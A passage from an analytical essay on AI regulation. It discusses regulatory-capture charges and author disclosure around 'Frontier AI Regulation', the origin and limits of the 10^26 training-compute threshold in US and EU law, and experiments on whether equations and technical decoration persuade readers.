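### Replies to the charge

The simplest reply is that nobody hid anything. The first page lists the affiliations and includes a note about Shavit's contract, so readers can discount the paper as much as they like. This is a fair answer to a charge of deception, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's employees wrote the part on licensing, because the title page gives only a rough account of who did what.

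Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that a regulator with too little expertise will know less than the companies it regulates, which makes regulatory capture more likely. They propose involving many interest groups in making rules, using independent experts, reviewing the rules regularly, rotating staff within the regulator, and making former regulators wait before they join a regulated company.

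All of these apply after a government has decided to regulate, not when somebody writes the proposal it will consider. The waiting period also applies in only one direction, so it wouldn't have affected Leung's move from OpenAI to the British government. There may be nothing wrong with such moves, since a government that wants technical staff has to find them somewhere, but they are one way a company's view of a problem can reach officials.

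The best reply to the charge of capture is probably that outsiders don't know enough to write good rules on their own. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is essential, and a theoretical result by Nolan McCarty, described by Moss and Carpenter, supports this. In a complex field, a regulator that honestly serves the public may still make decisions that favour the industry, because it needs information that only the industry has. The resulting regulation can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

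Critics of regulation draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws about specific technologies tend to favour established firms, and that companies such as Google will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. He prefers general law, such as liability for harm and fraud law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that AI companies are not the only danger, since lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry might use a central AI regulator to protect their incomes from competing AI systems.

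This is a stronger argument against a badly staffed regulator than against having a regulator at all. If most capture is weak, as Moss and Carpenter suspect, abolishing a captured rule would often harm the public more than the companies' influence on it had. Dependence on company knowledge is also partly a choice. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and better access to policymakers for groups outside the industry. Officials could then still use a paper by company employees, but have experts outside the industry check it.

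### What the companies did when there was a bill

The two kinds of capture imply different behaviour. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would likely have supported binding laws on frontier models, or at least not fought them. One that wanted to weaken regulation would likely have praised the idea in general but resisted particular bills.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, was an early test of the capture charge. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, it would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models, and large parts of the industry fought it hard. AI Now is a critic of the industry, but the companies' own letters broadly support its account. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024 and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic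 asked for substantial changes, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open-source models.

This record counts against the view that OpenAI wanted regulation as a barrier against competitors. However, SB 1047 did not require a licence, and a company could consistently want a federal licence while opposing a state safety law. Companies may also find it easy to support regulation until there is a bill. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

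The episode also shows that an employee's signature is weak evidence of the employer's position. OpenAI opposed a binding bill thirteen months after four people affiliated with it signed a paper in favour of regulation. Either the authors were freer than those alleging capture assume, or the company saw no harm in a proposal that no legislature had taken up, or both.

Companies without an author on the paper also had interests in regulation. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reported that IBM had about ten full-time AI lobbyists and Meta had about thirty lobbyists, and described both companies as opponents of regulation. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies or investors that stand to gain from weaker rules. Such accusations may still be correct, but they warrant as much suspicion as the proposals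 they criticize.

The later California law, SB 53, is harder to interpret. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, two years after first publishing safety rules of the kind the law requires. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study had said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it has little to change while its competitors have to catch up. The endorsement is equally consistent with that strategy and with Anthropic simply thinking the law was good. Even if the endorsement was strategic, the public gets published rules that a state can enforce, so the capture would probably be weak.

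So far the classic charge has the least support, since no legislature has adopted licensing. Some duties in the new laws resemble policies the companies already had. That pattern fits corrosive capture better, but it also fits a legislature that preferred to start with modest rules. Telling these two explanations apart would require knowing which stricter provisions lawmakers dropped and who asked them to. Formal comments to regulators are one place to look for company pressure, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence in them.

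### Company ties among the advocates of caution

Papers that urge caution about regulation can also have company ties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the article did not disclose links between five of its 17 authors and for-profit companies. They name Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang. Pineau led AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai.

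Five out of 17 is about 29%, not far below the 33% in *Frontier AI Regulation*. But readers of *Frontier AI Regulation* could see the companies' names. A legislator reading *A Path* would have seen university professors advising caution, and might have given their advice more weight than the same advice from a vice-president of Meta.

The nearest thing to a reply is a note from October 2024, in which the authors acknowledge that several of them have affiliations besides the universities listed and state that the article gives only their personal views. The note doesn't name those authors or the companies. Casper and colleagues reasonably regard this as insufficient, since a reader still can't tell whose interests are involved. The authors might answer that their company roles were well known and easy to look up, which is probably true for AI researchers but much less so for the officials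 the article was meant to advise.

Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive, but they show only an omission, and academics often list only the institution where they did the work. Casper and colleagues also take a side in the debate. They argue that demands for more evidence have often served to delay regulation, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels, and they defend rules that would make companies produce the evidence. They quote the governor's veto of SB 1047, in which he called for an approach rooted in evidence and science. Anthropic had written something similar about the young science of testing, but the resemblance doesn't prove that a company persuaded him.

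The undisclosed ties don't refute the case for caution. A call for evidence may be right even if its author owns shares in an AI company, as may a call for licences written by an OpenAI employee. But knowing who pays the authors helps readers decide how far to trust the parts that are hard to check.

### What a disclosure should contain

The two papers suggest what readers need. A useful statement would cover the following.

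- **Financial ties.** Authors should list every paid role and shareholding in a company that the proposal would affect, including contracts, board seats and companies they founded. Three years before publication seems a reasonable period. Shavit's note in *Frontier AI Regulation* is a good model for contracts.
- **Funding.** This means who paid for the workshop, the research and the non-profit authors' time.
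- **Authorship of the recommendations.** If a company's employee drafted the section on licences, the paper should say so. Asterisks for "significant contribution" are too vague.
- **Clearance.** Company authors should say whether their employer read the draft, asked for changes or could have stopped them from signing.
- **The employer's position.** A paper that recommends a law should give the companies' public positions on similar laws, with links to their letters. The authors can add these in a later version if a bill appears after the paper.
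- **Dissent.** Authors who reject a main recommendation should be able to say so by name, or at least the paper should give their number.

*Frontier AI Regulation* meets only part of this standard, and its title page doesn't mention shareholdings or clearance by employers. Some authors might refuse to sign under stricter rules, especially if their company treats internal review as confidential. The statement could then say that the company doesn't allow them to describe the review, which would be useful to readers.

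A full statement for a group of 59 could run to several pages, and few officials would read it. Most of it could go in an appendix if the essential fact appears next to the abstract. *Frontier AI Regulation* would have needed only one sentence, stating that nine of its 24 authors work for, or have worked under contract to, companies that develop AI models.

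## How 10^26 operations went from an appendix to a legal threshold

No legislature adopted the licences in *Frontier AI Regulation*, but several American drafters settled on a number that appears in its first appendix, 10^26 operations of training compute. A law for the most powerful models has to define them, preferably in terms a developer can check before training starts. The usual American threshold since 2023 has been 10^26, while the European Union uses 10^25.

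### The number in Appendix A

In Appendix A, Anderljung and colleagues look for a legal definition of frontier AI but concede that nobody has a rigorous way to predict whether a planned model will be dangerous. They "do not have a definite recommendation" but list some options. The simplest is to cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP".

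The same figure appears again at the end of the appendix as a possible exemption. Models trained with less than "(say) 1E26 FLOP" could be exempt so that small companies and academics needn't wonder whether the rules apply to them. Using the figure as a threshold for coverage implies that models above it might be dangerous, whereas using it as an exemption implies that models below it almost certainly aren't. The second claim was easier to defend in 2023, because people had some experience with models below the line and none with models above it. Both uses look identical in a statute, so a reader can't tell which claim the drafters meant.

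Anderljung and colleagues also saw ways the threshold could fail. To keep pace with better algorithms, they suggest lowering it by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Because someone could also take an open model from just below the threshold and train it further, they suggest minimal requirements on publishing models that used one or two orders of magnitude less compute, which would mean anything above 10^25 or 10^24 operations.

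### What 10^26 operations amount to

A standard approximation for language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust itself. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.67 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, comes out at 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the European line and below the American one.

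*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates the cost of reaching each threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed a chip that performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% efficiency and costs $2 an hour. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, or roughly 16,000 chips for three months, and cost $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which raised the estimate to $104 million, compared with $10.4 million for the EU's threshold of 10^25. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

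The price of a fixed amount of compute also falls. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) cite an estimate that the amount of AI chip computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, Clark's $104 million figure from March 2024 would have fallen to about $52 million by spring 2026.

### The laws that use it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than four months after the paper came out. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Secretary could revise both figures. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

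California's SB 1047 used the same number but covered only models that also cost at least 100 million dollars to build, according to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The two conditions were nearly equivalent in 2024, but as computing prices fell, the cost condition would have raised the effective threshold. At half the price, 100 million dollars would pay for about 2 × 10^26 operations. Better algorithms, meanwhile, gave a reason to lower the threshold.

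The governor vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes. New York's legislature also used it in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025.

| Measure | Threshold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
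| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations and a cost of at least $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations in the bill of June 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Unlike the American thresholds, the European one creates a presumption that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the data, and it can amend the threshold.

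### Did the number come from the paper?

The drafters of the executive order don't appear to have publicly explained where they got 10^26. KSL quotes Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, on why he used it. Developers had already tested the public models below the line for highly hazardous capabilities, he wrote, so the figure was a clear way to exclude models known to be safe in that respect. His reasoning is close to the exemption in Appendix A, but it doesn't show where the number came from. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told the same reporter that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before Biden's order, but didn't say from whom.

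The sequence of events does not prove that the paper was the source. The July version on arXiv predates the executive order, but the fourth version is dated eight days after it. The drafters could also have reached the same figure without reading the appendix. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, one of the largest models of 2023. Someone who wanted a round number that would cover the next generation of models but no existing ones would probably have chosen the next power of ten. The order's separate threshold for biology also has no counterpart in Appendix A, so the drafters must have done some of the work themselves or had other advice.

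Still, the paper was prominent and recent, and its subject was exactly what the drafters were trying to define, so it may well have influenced them. It could also have made a figure already in circulation look more respectable, an effect that would be hard to detect from the text of a law.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* and Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* both call the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. In one sense this objection is weak, because any rule that divides a continuous quantity has to draw the line somewhere, as speed limits and voting ages do. It is more serious if the number is far from where the line should be, or if readers take the exponent as a sign that somebody measured where danger begins. Experiments on mathematical presentation are relevant to how easily readers draw that inference.

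### What the scaling laws support

The second appendix of *Frontier AI Regulation* contains the main technical support for using compute at all. It concerns scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's loss changes as developers use more compute, data or parameters. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, for example, the next word in a text. In a simple form, leaving out the level below which it can't fall, the law is

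*L* = *a* × *C*^(−α),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is compute, and *a* and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Early studies of language models found an α of roughly 0.05. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%.

This is good evidence that a developer who uses more compute well will get a better predictor. But each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same 11%, whether from 10^20 to 10^21 operations or from 10^25 to 10^26. On a logarithmic chart the law is a straight line, with no bend or step that a regulator could use as a threshold. Scaling laws support using compute as the measure, perhaps in preference to parameter count, but they can't show that danger begins at 10^26 or any other figure.

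Anderljung and colleagues write that loss is an unreliable predictor of a model's performance on individual tasks, and that larger models have done worse on some tasks. Heim and Koessler describe the argument as a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

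The correlation across a chain like this falls quickly with each link. Suppose each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), and each quantity affects only the next one, linearly. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8^3, or about 0.51. That would be useful for deciding which models to examine first, but a poor basis for deciding which to ban.

### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

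The best-known criticism came from Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concludes that the existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She may not have changed her mind, since Appendix A made no firm recommendation.

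Hooker points out that none of the policies includes a reason for choosing 10^26 or 10^25. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these problems already exist in models far below either threshold. No model in use in July 2024 met the American threshold. She takes this as a sign that governments were preparing for hypothetical risks while giving too little attention to present ones, and asks them to say openly which future risks they have in mind.

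She also argues that compute predicts performance less and less well. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. This example compares parameters, but the legal thresholds are in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, so Falcon had more than 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. The example still supports her point, since the better model used much less compute, but it exaggerates the difference. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that smaller models do sometimes beat larger ones, but that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute.

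Hooker also complains that the laws define the operation count too loosely to prevent evasion. A developer might, for instance, use an old model to write training data for a new one and leave the old model's compute out of the total. She proposes a threshold that moves automatically to a set percentile of the models released each year, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at GovAI, defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that picks out models for reporting and testing. Citing Hooker, they agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They think the test results, not the compute, should then determine most of the safeguards. Other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then does a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital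 Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

They argue that a first filter mainly needs to be easy to measure and available early. A cloud provider can check how much compute a developer uses without seeing the model's design, and developers can't easily game the measure, because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model. A capability test is a better guide to risk, but nobody can run one before the model exists. Hooker's percentile has a similar weakness, since a company planning a model in January can't know where it will rank among the year's releases. A regulator could use the previous year's distribution, but then the threshold would always be somewhat out of date.

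Critics accuse Hooker of lacking nuance about what thresholds are for and of misrepresenting the laws. This is partly fair, because neither the executive order nor the AI Act treated 10^26 or 10^25 operations as proof of danger, and the main consequence of crossing the American threshold was having to report to the government.

But their defence of the threshold as a filter works much better for the harmless models it catches than for the dangerous ones it misses. The developer of a harmless model writes some reports, runs some tests and can later drop the extra precautions. A dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. A law with only a compute threshold has no such remedy, so Hooker's evidence about small models counts for more against that kind of law.

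Both sides are insiders to some degree. Cohere, which sells language models, turned Hooker's essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*, and *Frontier AI Regulation*'s lead author worked at GovAI.

### How quickly a fixed line slips

Suppose developers need *g* times less compute each year to reach the same capability. To keep covering equally capable models, a threshold first set at 10^26 operations must fall to 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. If *g* is 3, the threshold must fall by a factor of nine in two years, to about 1.1 × 10^25, almost exactly the EU's threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated *g* at about 6, with wide uncertainty. The lowest and highest rates in the table illustrate how much that uncertainty matters and are not Epoch's limits.

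| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent of 10^26 after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 |

On these assumptions, three years after the executive order, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach in October 2023 could take between about an eighth and a thousandth as many. Because the plausible answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred, a legislature can't set a formula confidently. This is a reason to prefer regular review, or the benchmark-based adjustment in Appendix A, to a fixed yearly cut.

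Lowering the threshold can also burden smaller developers. At Clark's prices, 2.8 × 10^24 operations cost about 2.9 million dollars, so a threshold that had kept up with a sixfold yearly gain would soon have reached start-ups and perhaps some universities. In 2023 one number could identify both the models that might be dangerous and the companies rich enough to pay for compliance, but it can't keep doing both. Heim and Koessler therefore see reasons to move a threshold in either direction, and would raise it if experience showed that the models it covered were safe or if society's defences improved.

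### Reasoning models and computing after training

Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, make the count harder to interpret. They can improve an answer by using more inference compute, the computing done when somebody uses a model, which doesn't add to the training total. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so one with 10^12 parameters uses about 2 × 10^17 operations to generate 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, or one five-hundred-millionth of 10^26. A company could run its model at great length on a few dangerous problems without approaching a legal threshold.

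The Institute for Law & AI reports that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 to 6 × 10^26, yet fall below an American threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate a 5- to 20-fold equivalent and suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten. They also expect these techniques to help the largest models at least as much as smaller ones, so the ranking of models wouldn't change much.

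Some of their 2024 advice is now less useful. They recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Developers of reasoning models have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and learns from its successes, so this rule would now leave out more of the computing that makes a model capable. The EU's approach looks better here, because developers should include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation under a recital to the AI Act.

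*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can come close to the larger one's abilities with much less compute, so it may stay under the threshold. In comments to a California working group in April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI accepted that distillation and inference could make compute thresholds obsolete. It still preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on developer size, and wanted officials to be able to update compute thresholds quickly.

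The federal government has since tried a threshold based on capabilities. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that an order of June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The results will determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Such a test measures the danger much more directly than a count of operations does, at least for cyberattacks. But a developer can calculate 6 × *N* × *D* before it buys any computing time, while it can't work out in advance how a finished model will do on a classified test.

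## Experiments on whether equations and technical style persuade

A threshold written with an exponent can look as if somebody measured it, and charts can make a policy paper look more rigorous than its argument is. Since about 2008, psychologists have tested roughly this kind of effect, usually by adding something technical but irrelevant to a text and comparing how people rate it with and without the addition. None of the experiments below specifically studied officials or legislators, and none used a paper on AI governance.

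### A meaningless equation

The experiment closest to this question is in Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, asking for people with a postgraduate degree who had read research reports. Each participant read the abstracts of two real papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", including an equation that Eriksson had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

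The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much individual gains varied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 0.19 |
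| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 0.22 |

Eriksson counts medicine among the fields where the effect didn't appear, but the medical group had only 16 people, which is too few to tell. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to 11.5 points. He suspects that a lack of mathematical training explains the differences between fields, though he didn't test this, and people who choose sociology differ from people who choose physics in other ways too. Experience of reading research didn't appear to weaken the effect, since the equation impressed people who had read more than 100 reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100.

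The experiment also lacks a useful control, an abstract with an irrelevant extra sentence in plain words. The added sentence made the abstract longer and claimed that the researchers had done more work, either of which could raise a rating even without the equation. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, so the case that technical decoration persuades people depends heavily on related research about neuroscience.

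### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that explained nothing further.

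The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

This result has held up fairly well. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the comparison for bad explanations five times, with a total of 797 people. Adding neuroscience raised the average rating every time. Pooling these five experiments with the original result gives a gain of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57).

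Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a preregistered online study, publishing their plan before they collected the data. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but analysed ratings from 430. Adding neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original study, theirs found no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Participants also had surprising trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and even some experts gave two or three points to an explanation that only restated the result.

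*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations were more satisfying, whether or not they mentioned the brain. Some of Eriksson's 4.7 points may therefore have come from the length of the extra sentence rather than the mathematics in it.

*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) gives the broadest estimate, based on 60 experiments with 13,088 participants in total. On average, neuroscience raised ratings by 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the neuroscience gave a higher rating than about 60% of those who didn't. Bennett and McLaughlin found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller. Results also varied so much that the effect in a new experiment could plausibly be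 anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations.

The differences between types of experiment matter more for policy than the average effect does. Effects were larger when people rated how satisfied they felt or how well they thought they understood, and smaller when they judged how convincing something was or reached a verdict as mock jurors. The mock jurors are probably the closest match to officials in this literature, because they had to make a decision. Technical material may give readers an unearned feeling of understanding more readily than it changes their decisions.

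Readers' existing opinions also matter. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Participants judged the study to be sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised the same study when it didn't. By analogy, a technical appendix might reassure legislators who already want regulation but do little to persuade others.

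### Brain images

The evidence that pictures persuade is much weaker. *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) describes three experiments on 156, 128 and 108 undergraduates. In the first, students read short invented articles with faulty reasoning, such as a claim that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activate the same part of the brain. Each article came with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture. Students thought the reasoning made more sense when they saw the brain image. They rated the writing higher with a bar graph than without a picture (2.90 against 2.77 out of 4), but they didn't rate the reasoning higher.

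In the second experiment, the brain image narrowly beat an equally colourful map of brain activity. McCabe and Castel report this difference as significant at the 5% level, but their result (*t* = 1.85 with 127 degrees of freedom) reaches that level only in a one-sided test. In the third experiment, a brain image made students agree more with a real BBC article about lie detection. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, respectively.

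Michael and colleagues tried to build on the third experiment, which had the largest effect, but couldn't reproduce that effect. They then repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people in total, including online workers, university students, school pupils and members of the public. One of the ten results, from a group of 68, was statistically significant. If the image had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance of getting at least one such result in ten. When the new data were pooled with McCabe and Castel's, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original.

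Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, also objected to the first experiments because a brain image conveys information, so a reader who gives it some weight isn't necessarily being misled. McCabe and Castel thought they had dealt with this, since their pictures only repeated what the text said. But the objection applies to any study of technical style, because an experimenter has to establish that an element conveys no information before treating its influence as a mistake. That was easy for Eriksson's equation and would be much harder for a chart of AI progress.

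### Equations can also put readers off

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in 649 papers published in 1998 in three leading journals of ecology and evolution. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from nontheoretical papers. Long papers with many equations were cited more by other theorists, but not enough to make up for the loss.

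This was a study of existing papers, so it can't show that deleting equations would attract more readers. Papers with many equations tend to be more theoretical, and field biologists may not need to cite them. Equations in appendices had no measurable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. The result still usefully qualifies Eriksson's, because his participants had to rate both abstracts, whereas a biologist who encounters many equations can stop reading.

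Machine learning, the field whose layout the governance preprints borrow, may be different. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) examined how long it takes to reproduce published results. Papers with no equations tended to take longer, and those with up to about five per page tended to take less time. This too is only a correlation, but an obvious explanation is that anyone rebuilding a system needs to know exactly what it computes.

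### Porter and Romer on the authority of numbers

The experiments are based on the assumption that technical material persuades by impressing the reader. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued instead that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgement, because a calculation looks impersonal and so protects them against accusations of bias. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed elaborate cost-benefit rules for dams and waterways while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. French state engineers had more prestige and could rely more on their own discretion.

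On Porter's account, a regulator can know that a numerical threshold is crude and still want it, because it is easier to defend in court than a judgement that one company's model seems dangerous. Better mathematical training wouldn't remove that motive. His account seems to fit compute thresholds better than the laboratory studies do, though it is a historical interpretation and doesn't measure how much any one number influenced a decision.

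In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer criticized authors who mix words and symbols without tying them tightly together, a style he called "mathiness". The mathematics may be correct, but the words go beyond what it proves, and readers can't easily see where the argument moves from one to the other. He complained, for example, about a growth model in which an input to production is called "location" but the word isn't connected to anything measurable.

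Governance preprints can have this problem even with very few equations. A preprint may cite a scaling law, which relates compute to a precisely defined loss, and then discuss "capabilities" and "danger", neither of which has a comparable definition. Eriksson's participants could in principle have noticed that the equation had nothing to do with foraging, but readers are less likely to notice the kind of slip Romer describes, because every element is relevant to the subject.

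### What carries over to governance papers

Most governance preprints contain hardly any equations. Their technical appearance comes from diagrams, taxonomies, thresholds, long reference lists and typesetting, which most of the experiments didn't test. The closest test is McCabe and Castel's bar graph, which made articles seem better written but not better reasoned. None of the experiments compares reactions to the same proposal presented as a two-column paper with 286 references and as a plain memo. That experiment would be cheap to run, and civil servants would be the ideal participants.

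The effect on officials could be smaller or larger than in the laboratory. Eriksson's participants rated two abstracts side by side, and Bennett and McLaughlin found stronger effects when people could make such comparisons, so an official who reads only one paper may be less affected. But many officials trained in law or social science, which makes them more like the participants who were impressed by Eriksson's equation. Eriksson also notes that the prestige of authors and their institutions is known to influence judgements of research, and most of these papers list prestigious authors or institutions on the first page.

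The experiments also tested a fairly weak form of decoration, a sentence or a picture added to a finished text. *PseudoBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how AI research agents produce pseudoscience, grades reports on a scale where a few mostly decorative formulas score 2 and a complete formal framework that makes the claim look rigorous scores 5. The scale provides no evidence about human readers, but by its standards Eriksson tested about a 2. A governance paper may organise its whole argument around a taxonomy or a framework, which the experiments did not test.

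A technical element of a proposal is informative if a reader could use it to find a mistake. The 2020 coalition report, for example, gives training times with and without secure enclaves, and another team could run the same test and get a different answer. An explicit model, even a simple one, is also informative, because a critic can change one assumption and see how the result changes. Typesetting doesn't help a reader judge whether the proposal is right, and a long reference list helps only readers who look up the references.

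### The removal test

A reader can check whether a technical element supports a paper's argument by removing it and seeing whether any conclusion changes. Eriksson's equation fails this test because both abstracts are complete without it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* includes a chart of language models improving abruptly with scale, which is the most visible support for its claim that abilities can appear abruptly. Without the chart, a regulator might be more willing to rely on forecasts from smaller models and less insistent on testing large ones throughout training. But the main conclusion, that governments should regulate development as well as use, doesn't depend on the chart, because a developer can also overlook an ability that improved gradually. The chart gives readers a reason to worry somewhat more about surprises, but no reason to prefer licences to voluntary certificates.

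If several charts support the same claim, removing any one of them may change nothing, so it is better to remove them together. A diagram may be worth keeping even if the argument stands without it, because it makes the proposal easier to follow. For a number, such as the 10^26 threshold, changing the value is more informative than deleting it. If nothing else in the paper would have to change with it, the paper hasn't given a reason for that value.

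## Review before publication: think tanks, journals and preprints compared

A reader who checks whether an argument holds up without its chart is doing part of a referee's job. It is hard to tell whether referees do this, because most journals keep their comments private. But one well-known governance paper exists as both a preprint and a journal article, so readers can at least see what changed between the two versions.

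### From arXiv to *Science*

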